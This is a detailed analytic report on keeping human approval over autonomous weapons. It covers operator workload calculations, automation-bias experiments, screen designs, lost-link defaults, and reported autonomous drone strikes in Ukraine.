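| Change | Requests without an answer in time |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Half as many requests | 30% |
| Software deletes each request the moment it expires | 29% |
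| Radar detects targets at 4,200 m | 27% |
| Second operator shares the queue | 22% |
| Average handling time drops to 20 s | 20% |

Deleting expired requests takes almost no effort and helps a good deal, because an operator still studying an expired request delays the next one. Doubling the staff helps more, but it can't bring the figure below 20%, because adding people doesn't make slow decisions faster. A better screen that cuts the average to 20 seconds helps slightly more than a second operator. The screen has to save that time by helping operators reorient faster, for example by showing the camera image, the track and the reason for the request together. If operators save the time by looking less carefully, they may just be trusting the machine more, in which case waiting for their answer achieves nothing.

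Earlier warning is the most dependable way to help one operator handle drones that arrive together. Each additional simultaneous request takes 30 seconds, during which a drone flying at 40 m/s covers 1,200 m, so the radar must detect the drones that much farther away. One operator could handle two drones at once if the radar detected them at 3,480 m, and five if it detected them at 7,080 m. A small drone may be hard to detect at that distance, and a ridge can block even a stronger radar's view, so a second sensor on the far side of the ridge may be more useful than a stronger radar at the base.

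Grouped requests let the operator answer for a whole formation at once, which Directive 3000.09 allows for a specific group of targets. They save time only if judging a group takes little longer than judging one object. If the gun halves the number of requests by pairing drones, late answers drop from 45% to 30%, but they return to 45% if each pair takes the operator 40 seconds instead of 30. A mistaken answer also applies to the whole group. A light aircraft that happens to fly near four drones could be counted as the fifth member of the formation, so the software should group only objects it has tracked moving together and should let the operator remove one without refusing the rest.

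Decisions that people make before the attack save the operator the most time. If a commander opens certain map cells over empty ground for two hours, the operator gets no requests about drones in those cells. Carey's essay for the Lieber Institute goes further and argues that approving each engagement is worse than no safeguard if it works only in ideal conditions, because a person who approves targets within seconds merely endorses the machine's judgment. The argument holds for the 8-second case but not for a lone drone at 40 m/s.

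The number of simultaneous drones at which consent mode stops working lies between those cases, and the base can calculate it in advance. With one operator and detection at 3,000 m, it is two. Before an attack, the commander should decide who joins the operator when a second drone appears, which targets the gun may then engage in veto mode, and which must still wait for a person's approval even if that means letting a drone through.

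## Whether the operator's approval is a real check

Making the gun wait for a person's approval can let a drone through, so it makes sense only if the person catches some of the gun's mistakes. Two opposite habits can prevent this. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, such as approving a shot at a light aircraft because the software labelled it a drone. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even though it is accurate enough to use, such as refusing to fire at a real drone because the software was wrong last week. Algorithm aversion may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

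Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Approving a wrongful request is an error of commission. If the software labels an attacking drone a bird and sends no request, an operator who fails to notice the drone on the radar makes an error of omission. The main experiments below measured only errors of commission, so they don't show how often operators miss attackers that the software also missed.

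### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the base-defence gun's problem. The experiment, run in May 2025, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three features.

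In eight of the nine versions of a round, the cadets gave an answer and then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the screen described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In the ninth version, they received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

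Kahn and colleagues used 702 civilians as a comparison group, all of them 25 or younger and university-educated. They came from a nine-country survey that used the same task in 2022, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the picture. Civilians switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 9.0% of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages understate the problem, because the advice was right in about half of the rounds and so could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimated that civilians followed wrong advice 18% of the time and cadets 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. There were so few cadets that their true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4%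 to 12%.

Deferring to the machine is only one way to approve a wrongful shot. An operator can also misjudge the aircraft unaided and agree with the software for that reason. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. If those scores carried over to the timed rounds, people would have ended up agreeing with wrong advice at roughly these rates:

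Cadets: 23% (own mistakes) + 8% (deferring) = 31%

Civilians: 48% (own mistakes) + 18% (deferring) = 66%

The civilians' rate is slightly above the 63% at which the gun in the earlier example does better without an operator. The estimate is rough, since the time limit probably made people less accurate than they would be in practice. Some of the wrong advice also called an enemy aircraft friendly, which would prevent a shot rather than cause one. But about three-quarters of the cadets' total comes from their own mistakes. A buyer who worries only about automation bias could overlook the simpler problem that operators can't tell the aircraft apart.

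### What the other figures show

Kahn and colleagues also measured how often people changed their first answer, whether or not the advice was right. They report 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in their tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in their text, and do not explain the difference. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could change an answer, would lower the table figures only to about 12% and 20%. In both the tables and the text, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians.

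The text also reports that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the effect of testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because people should rely more on a system that has passed its tests. In the experiment, though, the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a description. If a manufacturer describes a gun's software as combat-proven, operators may give the software's labels more weight, whether or not the claim is true.

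The results on algorithm aversion are harder to use because they seem to include rounds in which the correct advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues classify 45% of the civilians' rounds and 44% of the cadets' as rejections of correct advice, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and four-ninths of the versions paired them with an AI, which gives an expected 1,560 rounds. The published count of 1,592 is close to that total, which suggests that the rounds in which person and machine agreed were not removed. The true rate of aversion is therefore probably much lower.

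The cause of the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suspect it is West Point's training, which teaches every cadet something about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. The cadets did know more about AI, but neither that knowledge nor general trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group people belonged to. West Point also selects its students, and the 236 cadets were the 45% who responded to an email offering a little course credit. They took part three years after the civilians, by which time many people had learned from chatbots that AI can be confidently wrong. The cadets' lower deference is encouraging, but the study cannot show that a training course would have the same effect on a gun crew.

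### When the machine answers first

Participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice. An operator sees the machine's classification first, because a request to fire at a drone already identifies the object as a drone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Psychologists call this anchoring. Operators answering a weapon's requests to fire would therefore probably defer more often than the cadets and civilians did.

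The experiment's advice was also wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy a gun with that error rate. Better software can make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 200 correct requests in a row has had no reason to doubt the next one. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and repeatedly ask for permission. Their position paper draws mostly on office work and programming, but those users, like weapon operators, have to approve one request after another.

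The low stakes of the experiment could have had the opposite effect. A wrong answer had no consequences for the cadets, while an operator who knows that people may die might look much harder at the picture. It is unclear whether that extra care would make up for anchoring and habit, which is a good reason to measure operators' performance on the actual screen.

### Evidence from the public and from soldiers

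Horowitz and Kahn's full survey covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each country, and measured their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. If they are right, a short introductory course could make operators defer to AI more, but the survey compared people with different existing backgrounds and did not test the effect of training.

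Half the advice was right, so switching answers was not always a mistake. People who got all five practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with about 18% for those with perfect scores. Taking advice after five failures in a row is sensible and should not be counted as bias.

Kahn and colleagues present their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* arguably fits that description too. In its experiment, army participants received directives about whether to engage each of 54 targets, with 20 seconds to respond and a warning that the directives might be wrong. Those who took directives from a computer were less accurate and less aware of the situation. Less experienced users ignored the directives altogether and fired as they saw fit. The same design can thus lead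 one soldier to defer to the directives and another to ignore them, and averaging their results would hide the problem.

### Showing information or recommending a shot

Automated aids help people when the aids work correctly. In the first of two experiments on a supervisory control task, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people with an aid did better than people working manually, both on the main task and on a simultaneous second task. The danger arises when the aid is wrong, and its effect then depends partly on what it displays.

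Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested this in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. In a "sensor-to-shooter" exercise, 18 participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Some versions of the software organised information and left the choice to the participant, while others recommended what to do. The software was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Correct recommendations sped up decisions. At 80% reliability, wrong recommendations reduced participants' accuracy more than wrong information did, while at 60% both reduced it.

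For the base-defence gun, this favours a request that puts the camera image and radar track ahead of a large "APPROVE DRONE?" button. The image lets operators reach their own conclusion, whereas with only the button they have to find fault with the machine's. The experiment was small, and its participants chose between pairings of units rather than deciding whether to spare a possible civilian, so it supports the principle better than any particular layout.

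### Consent against veto

Few experiments have compared consent and veto directly. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), 12 people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. Each person worked under manual control, consent and veto. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, but nobody knew this in advance. Participants performed better under consent than under either manual control or veto.

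One plausible reason is that having to give approval keeps people involved while leaving most of the work to the software. The result should not be generalised to a mass attack, because operators have time to approve each step with four slow drones but would not with forty. With 12 participants divided between the two levels of accuracy, the result is also little evidence of how often people catch a rare mistake.

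Veto mode may make it easier for operators to let the machine fire. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Doing nothing permits the shot only in veto mode, so this research suggests that doubtful operators would spare an aircraft more often in consent mode, even with unlimited time. However, its subjects were not operating weapons.

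### The dispute over time pressure

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Rice and colleagues (2008) as having found greater dependence on automation under time limits, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) as having found less.

Differences between the tasks may account for this. Rieger and Manzey's participants inspected X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. In the first experiment, the software's advice came before the image, and shorter inspection times hurt performance whether or not people had the software's help. In the second, the advice came after participants had inspected the image, and shorter times hurt only the people working without the software. The effect of time pressure can therefore depend on whether the advice comes before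 or after the person's own inspection.

Whether operators check the software's answer also depends on how much time they save by accepting it. People in a hurry will be tempted to accept it if they would otherwise have to search a large scene. When they can inspect a single picture in a few seconds, ignoring the advice may be quicker than reading it. The base-defence gun's operator has to compare an image, a track and perhaps a flight plan to check the label, so approving it unchecked is much faster.

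An operator who relies more on the software isn't always more biased. Suppose an operator identifies 95% of aircraft correctly in 20 seconds but only 60% in 5 seconds, and the software is right 90% of the time. Relying on the software is a mistake when the operator has 20 seconds. With only 5 seconds it is reasonable, but the operator is then no longer a check on the software.

Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment shows why it helps to measure reliance and errors separately. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate displayed. Half the images had a time limit. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right when working alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one. The time limit did not make these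 errors more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and moved their wrong estimates further from the truth.

A gun's operator answers yes or no rather than giving a percentage, so a larger error of judgment could change a refusal to an approval. The pathologists' 7% is therefore not a safe estimate for hurried operators. In the aircraft survey, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by three or four percentage points, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid a feature, so it is unclear which caused the increase.

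### Do experts defer less?

Experts usually rely less on software's advice when the task is familiar. In the pathology experiment, participants with more professional experience, and those more confident in their own unaided judgment, relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also cite Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), who found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when software disagreed with them. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) offer part of the explanation in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*: people who know a field well can often decide from the raw data and have less need for the software to explain its answer.

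The protection that expertise gives an operator has limits. Ziadeh and Knoche report that studies still disagree on whether experts in a field show automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI too, particularly on tasks slightly outside their expertise, such as an experienced programmer working in an unfamiliar language. The equivalent at the base would be an operator who has watched thousands of drones and light aircraft but never an ultralight. That operator may feel fully qualified to approve the shot, and the software is also weakest on ultralights.

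Operators also lose expertise if the machine does all the identifying. Bainbridge made this point about industrial operators in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that it applies to people overseeing AI agents. An operator who spends a year confirming the machine's labels gets little practice at identifying tracks. A base could counter this by having operators regularly identify unlabelled recordings of tracks when they are off watch.

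### Remedies and their price in seconds

In the base-defence example, the operator needs 30 of the 48 available seconds, which leaves 18 for measures that make the judgment more careful. The table uses the earlier queue calculation to show how the extra time affects the operator's handling of requests when others are waiting. The added seconds are guesses that a buyer would have to replace with measurements.

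| Remedy | Added time per request | Time for one request | Late answers at one request a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 30 s | 45% |
| Show reasons against firing | 3 s | 33 s | 52% |
| Operator judges before seeing the label | 5 s | 35 s | 56% |
| Operator opens the raw radar and camera data | 10 s | 40 s | 67% |
| All three | 18 s | 48 s | 82% |

When there is only one drone, the operator has time for all three steps, but with no margin. On a busy night, the steps would make many answers late instead of wrong, and approving fire on a real drone too late is as useless as wrongly refusing it. The base might therefore require the full procedure for objects that could be crewed aircraft and a shorter one for drones that a camera has clearly identified.

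**Judging before seeing the machine's answer** has the best support. It counters anchoring, and in Rieger and Manzey's second experiment, where the advice came last, people with the software's help coped better with short inspection times. On the gun's screen, the operator would see an unlabelled object and choose "drone", "crewed aircraft" or "can't tell" before the software's label appeared. The gun would accept approval only if the operator's choice and the software's label were both "drone", and would otherwise hold fire and call a second person. The operator would still know from the request itself that the software had flagged the object as a possible target. The software could disguise this by also sending harmless objects for identification, but each of those would take up time.

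**Showing raw sensor data** ranks close behind. Rovira and colleagues' results support it, and operators cannot catch a mistake if the evidence of it isn't on the screen. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their accuracy analysis because one feature was hidden and nobody could check the advice. An operator looking at a blurred ultralight in haze is in much the same position. More data of the same quality would only take longer to read, and a "can't tell" button that holds fire would be more useful.

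**Giving reasons against firing** has mixed results. A screen might show the operator that the object's speed also fits a light aircraft, or that a flight plan puts one nearby. In some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, evidence against a recommendation made users feel better informed and think longer about it. Others found no benefit, only more mental work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, as finding that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that prompt people to verify the output themselves work best. For a gun, the reasons should come from something other than the recognition software, which may report high confidence in a wrong identification.

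**Forced pauses** have a good rationale but little direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend points of friction that make people stop and think, but they report no experiment with them. If the "fire" button stays locked for 10 seconds after the operator opens a request, an operator who takes 20 seconds to judge loses no time. The lock delays only approvals that would have taken less than 10 seconds. It does most harm in a mass attack. If five obvious drones arrive together and each needs only a 4-second glance, the operator can reorient and approve all five in 30 seconds. With the lock, this takes 60 seconds, and the last drones get through. A pause also doesn't ensure that the operator uses the time to look, so it works better combined with a question the operator has to answer.

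Training adds no time at the screen, and may save some if it helps operators recognise aircraft faster. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training but don't prove one. The practice scores suggest that courses should begin with aircraft recognition, before general lessons about AI. Courses should also show operators the mistakes their gun's software makes and cases where the crew wrongly overruled it, so that reducing automation bias doesn't simply increase algorithm aversion.

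**Planted errors** are false requests, mixed in with real ones, that the operator should refuse. They can also test the crew. The evidence for using them is indirect. Lyell and Coiera found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when a machine's accuracy varied. One planted request for every 20 real ones would raise the share of late answers in the queue example from 45% to about 47%. The gun must be unable to fire on a planted request even if the operator approves it, and the software should not plant any during an attack.

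Planted errors can also make operators refuse too much. In the earlier calculation of expected losses, the operator approved 20% of wrongful requests and rejected 5% of rightful ones, for a total loss of 2.85 points. Suppose planted errors halve the wrongful approvals to 10% but make the operator suspicious enough to reject 15% of rightful requests. The loss becomes:

(0.05 × 0.10 × 100) + (0.95 × 0.1925 × 20) = 0.50 + 3.66 = 4.16

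The operator now catches more of the machine's mistakes, but more drones get through, so the base is worse off under those penalties. With a penalty of 1,000 points for a wrongful shot, the same change would reduce the loss from 11.85 to 8.66. Whether planted errors are worth using therefore depends on the penalty the commander has set for a wrongful death, and judging this requires counting the operator's wrong refusals as carefully as the wrong approvals.

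## What the machine does when no answer comes

At one request a minute, the operator of the base-defence gun answers 45% of them too late, however good their judgment is. In those cases the machine follows its default on silence, which is what it does when a request gets no answer in time. Someone chose that default long before the attack, and on a busy night it determines the outcome of almost as many engagements as the operator's answers do.

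The default also determines which mode the gun is in. A gun that asks for permission, waits 48 seconds and then fires if no one answers is in veto mode, even if its manual calls the request an approval procedure. If the radio link fails while the gun is in veto mode and the gun carries on as before, it enters unsupervised mode without anyone deciding that it should.

Suppose the operator sees a light aircraft on the camera and presses "do not fire", but the answer never reaches the gun. In consent mode the gun does not fire, but in veto mode it fires on the aircraft even though the operator has refused the attack.

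The gun's software can't determine from silence alone whether the operator is busy, wounded or cut off. A simple remedy is to have the operator's console send an automatic signal every second. While the signal keeps arriving, the link works, and the gun can pass an unanswered request to a second person. If the signal stops, the gun should leave veto mode at once.

### Five defaults and what each one loses

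| Default on silence | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No attack without a person's approval | The target escapes, or reaches the people the weapon protects |
| Keep tracking | A late answer can still be useful | Battery or fuel, and possibly concealment |
| Return | The weapon | The mission, and the flight home may lead the enemy to the crew |
| Finish an attack on a target a person already chose | The person's choice of target | The chance to cancel if something changes |
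| Select a target under conditions approved before launch | The attack, even if the link never works | Any human look at the target |

A gun can hold fire and keep tracking for as long as it has power. A small attack drone has a few minutes of battery, often too little to fly home, so if it holds fire it usually comes down with its explosive still aboard. The drone's designers therefore have a stronger reason to choose one of the last two defaults.

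In a hypothetical example, an army launches 100 attack drones. The link to the operator lasts to the end for 40 of them, fails after the operator has locked a target for 30, and fails before that for the other 30. If every drone that loses its link holds fire, the army makes 40 attacks. If drones finish attacks on locked targets, it makes 70, all on targets that a person chose. If the rest also select their own targets, it makes 100, but nobody has seen the last 30 targets. If 5% of those 30 are civilian, letting the drones select them adds, on average, 28.5 attacks on military targets and 1.5 on civilians.

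The 2023 US directive sets no default for a lost link, so an American buyer has to specify one.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer transmits radio noise on the same frequencies, strong enough to drown out the pilot's commands or the video. The link is often weakest just before impact, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the enemy's jammers and low enough for hills or buildings to block the signal. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both armies jam so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before reaching their targets.

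Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers the drone through this last part of the flight. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. The software then follows that object from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link is lost. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert, describes a strike in November 2025 in which a Ukrainian drone lost its link and still hit a Russian tank that a person had selected.

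Figures on how widely this is used and how well it works come mostly from interested parties. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claims that its guidance module, which costs from $150, raises hit rates two to five times. McAuliffe cautions that reliable numbers are unavailable and that drones with this autonomy appear to be a small percentage of the millions in use.

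A drone flying at 25 m/s takes 20 seconds to cover 500 m. In that time a civilian car may stop beside the target, or the target's crew may climb out with their hands up. A pilot with a working link can steer away, but if the link is lost, nobody can carry out the duty to cancel the attack. Nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight either, and armies accept this because the person who fired had recent information about the target. The case for letting a drone finish its attack also depends on recent information, and it weakens the farther from the target the software can take over.

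Terminal guidance can also turn into target selection. Suppose smoke hides the tank for three seconds and the software then locks on to a similar vehicle nearby that no person chose. A specification should therefore state how long the software may search for a lost target, how closely a new object must match the old one, and where the drone goes if nothing matches.

The Ukrainian system closest to the base-defence gun is a new kind of interceptor, a drone that attacks other drones. According to Outlook India, the defence ministry said in June that the operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, which the interceptor can then complete by itself. If the link fails before the order, the interceptor has no target, but if it fails afterwards, the operator can no longer call the interceptor back.

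### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. One struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. In August, The New York Times reported that software aboard the drone had selected its final target, probably propane tanks.

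Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that Ukrainian investigators gave the newspaper. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. The investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified which kinds of object the drone would attack.

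The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could steer or stop the drone. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an operator's antenna either, so the claim that software selected the target rests on the code and on the word of the Ukrainian specialists who examined it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Nvidia recognised its module in photographs from recovered drones, which confirms the hardware but not what the software did. The reporters saw wreckage from two drones, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Outlook India adds that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. The press investigation is serious, but most of its evidence comes from one side in the war.

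Experts also disagree about what to call the strike. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the newspaper it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. McAuliffe calls it "partial autonomy", because people chose the general area and software chose the point to strike. Accounts of the same investigation differ on how much the people chose. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station, while Hindustan Times reports that they sent it to an area without designating a target.

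If the investigators are right, no one could approve or stop the drone's attack after launch, so it was in unsupervised mode. But because it was sent to one petrol station, its software had much less to decide than if it had been sent to search a whole district.

The three deaths are weak evidence about how well machines recognise targets, because the drone failed to clear a building on its way in rather than mistaking people for propane tanks. A pilot might have seen the building in time, though pilots crash drones too. Human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it is trying to spare them, and a pilot might have approved this attack, since people had already chosen to send drones at a petrol station, which is normally a civilian object.

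### The reported test near Bakhmut

There is much less evidence for an earlier case. In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that his side had once used drones that found and killed soldiers on their own. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their software recognised within a set area. Their operators could not see video or intervene. Kokhanovskyy said piloted drones sent to check afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

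Kokhanovskyy was not at the test. Inshe TV's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026) reports that an unnamed military unit ran it and that the defence ministry did not answer questions about it. No video shows the drones hitting anyone, and soldiers found dead on an active front may have died from other causes. The date is also uncertain, because Kokhanovskyy placed the test two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

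McAuliffe doubts that the drones selected their own targets, because reports describe them as pre-programmed. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed. However, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, retells it as an established event that killed at least two combatants.

Official Ukrainian policy opposes such attacks. According to Glavcom, a person must identify and confirm the target, and the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy said, however, that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the ban. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes the ban as covering attacks on humans. If it covers only those, it may permit the tests that Mykhailo Fedorov,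 a former defence minister, described to The New York Times, in which a Ukrainian system selected fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. No deaths have been reported from those tests.

Russia's idea of human control is looser. McAuliffe writes that a person must be able to set a weapon's parameters or deactivate it, but does not have to verify each target. A drone with no antenna does not meet even the deactivation condition once it is in the air.

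### What becomes of responsibility without a link

When a weapon selects targets under conditions that someone approved before launch, investigators have little evidence to examine afterwards. Gerald Mako points out in his Small Wars Journal article that an attack without a data link may leave no operator's log and no video. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the drone's instructions only because the computer survived and its makers had left it unencrypted.

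León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, argues that once a drone loses its link, people can be blamed only for what they did before launch. Those people chose a category of target and never saw the object or person the drone attacked. International criminal law generally requires intent tied to a particular attack, so he thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills someone unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

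He has identified a real gap, but it is narrower when the deaths were foreseeable. A commander who sends a drone to attack propane tanks in an inhabited city can foresee that people nearby may die, whichever tank the software selects. The force can also keep better evidence by storing a copy of the software, the list of target types and the map at the base before launch, with the name of whoever approved them. These records will show what the commander allowed, though they won't include the drone's camera footage.

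### Whether approval can still be the main safeguard

Michael Carey, who proposes map cells that would fix a weapon's autonomy before launch, concludes from the war in Ukraine that approval of each engagement cannot be the primary safeguard. His essay for the Lieber Institute cites a Ukrainian commander who describes a zone about 25 km deep on each side of the front, where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming routinely breaks links in this zone, and human input often ends when the pilot locks the target, hundreds of metres before impact.

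Some links survive interference. Carey accepts that a drone trailing a fibre-optic cable has a link no one can jam, and Hindustan Times reports that Russia was the first to use such drones at scale. The cable carries the video and the pilot's decision, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Russia has also used networks in which drones relay one another's signals. These networks can route around a weak link but still depend on radio.

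Carey also allows for "permissive environments", where jamming is light. His argument is weakest for a fixed gun, because a buried cable can connect it to its operator.

When the link does fail, Carey's argument proves less than he claims. If silence means "hold fire", a broken link prevents attacks but can't cause a wrongful one. Requiring approval then still protects civilians in the jammed area, though it lets some targets escape. Carey has shown that this loss is serious, but that is an argument about military usefulness. His own scheme has the same drawback, since a weapon whose map permission has expired must hold fire if its most restrictive mode needs a person's approval and the link is down.

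If a weapon regularly does nothing when no answer comes, its users will be tempted to change that default. Carey quotes a British armed forces minister who said that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". Unless someone defines "when required" before the battle, a crew under attack will decide what it means. An army that wants approval to remain the main safeguard needs cable links to its drones, or other weapons that can reach a jammed area, so that crews who lose contact with a drone don't have to let it fire without approval.

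### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

Links and sensors usually fade in and out rather than fail permanently, and each return raises the question of what the weapon may now do. Burak Oktenli, who proposed matching a machine's authority to the stakes, addressed this problem in another essay for the Modern War Institute in August 2026.

In his example, a drone is circling within an area its commander has approved when it loses its link and its satellite navigation, and smoke obscures its view. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a second. If the software simply reverses the withdrawal when readings improve, it restores full permission immediately, on the basis of a single good reading after half a minute of bad ones.

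Oktenli's rule is that permission should shrink at once and recover slowly. Recovery should require sustained good evidence, independent confirmation, new operator input, or some combination of these. He gives no universal figures, because a gun facing a mass attack and a drone flying near civilians need different ones.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. The commander has allowed the base-defence gun to fire at small drones over empty ground without asking. Under a single threshold, the gun may do so whenever the software's confidence that the object is a drone is at least 0.90. Under the slow rule, it loses permission when confidence falls below 0.90 and regains it only after confidence has stayed above 0.97 for 10 seconds. Each confidence figure in the table holds until the next row.

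| Time | Confidence | Single threshold | Slow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.95 | May fire | May fire |
| 5 s | 0.88 | Must ask | Must ask |
| 8 s | 0.92 | May fire | Must ask |
| 11 s | 0.89 | Must ask | Must ask |
| 14 s | 0.91 | May fire | Must ask |
| 17 s | 0.87 | Must ask | Must ask |
| 20 s | 0.98 | May fire | Must ask |
| 30 s | 0.98 | May fire | May fire |

With the single threshold, the gun loses and regains permission three times in 15 seconds, although the evidence has hardly changed. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". A gun that is already aiming could fire at 8 seconds, when permission first briefly returns. Engineers prevent the same flicker in a thermostat by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one, a technique called hysteresis. Under the slow rule, a reading of 0.93 neither withdraws the gun's permission nor restores it. A dip to 0.96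 during the 10 seconds restarts the count.

The delay leaves less time to stop a drone. If the drone is 2,000 m away when the gun loses permission, it will be 1,000 m away when permission returns 25 seconds later, 10 seconds from the 600 m limit. The gun can send the operator a request while it waits. The link takes 4 of the 35 seconds before the drone reaches the limit, which leaves the operator 31 seconds to give an answer that takes 30. If the gun loses permission when the drone is 1,500 m away, the operator has only 18.5 seconds, and permission returns 2.5 seconds after the drone reaches the limit. The gun holds fire throughout. This lets a drone through, but if the object is a light aircraft, the slow rule has saved it from a gun that would otherwise have been free to fire at 8 seconds.

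A label that holds steady for ten seconds can still be wrong, because the same blurred image produces the same mistake every time. The software could label the ultralight in haze "drone, 0.99" for a full minute. For anything that might be a crewed aircraft, independent confirmation or an operator's answer is a better condition for recovery than time alone.

Oktenli would also tie each recovered permission to the evidence that justified it. If the track, the navigation data or the software version changes before the shot, the permission lapses. Without this condition, a gun could regain permission by tracking a drone for ten seconds and then fire at an aircraft that crossed the drone's path.

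### Jamming to gain safety

If a weapon loses permission to attack whenever its link or sensors degrade, an enemy can stay safe from it by jamming continuously. Oktenli raises this objection himself. He replies that keeping full permission "simply converts uncertainty into permission", because the jamming still degrades the weapon's information and the weapon attacks anyway.

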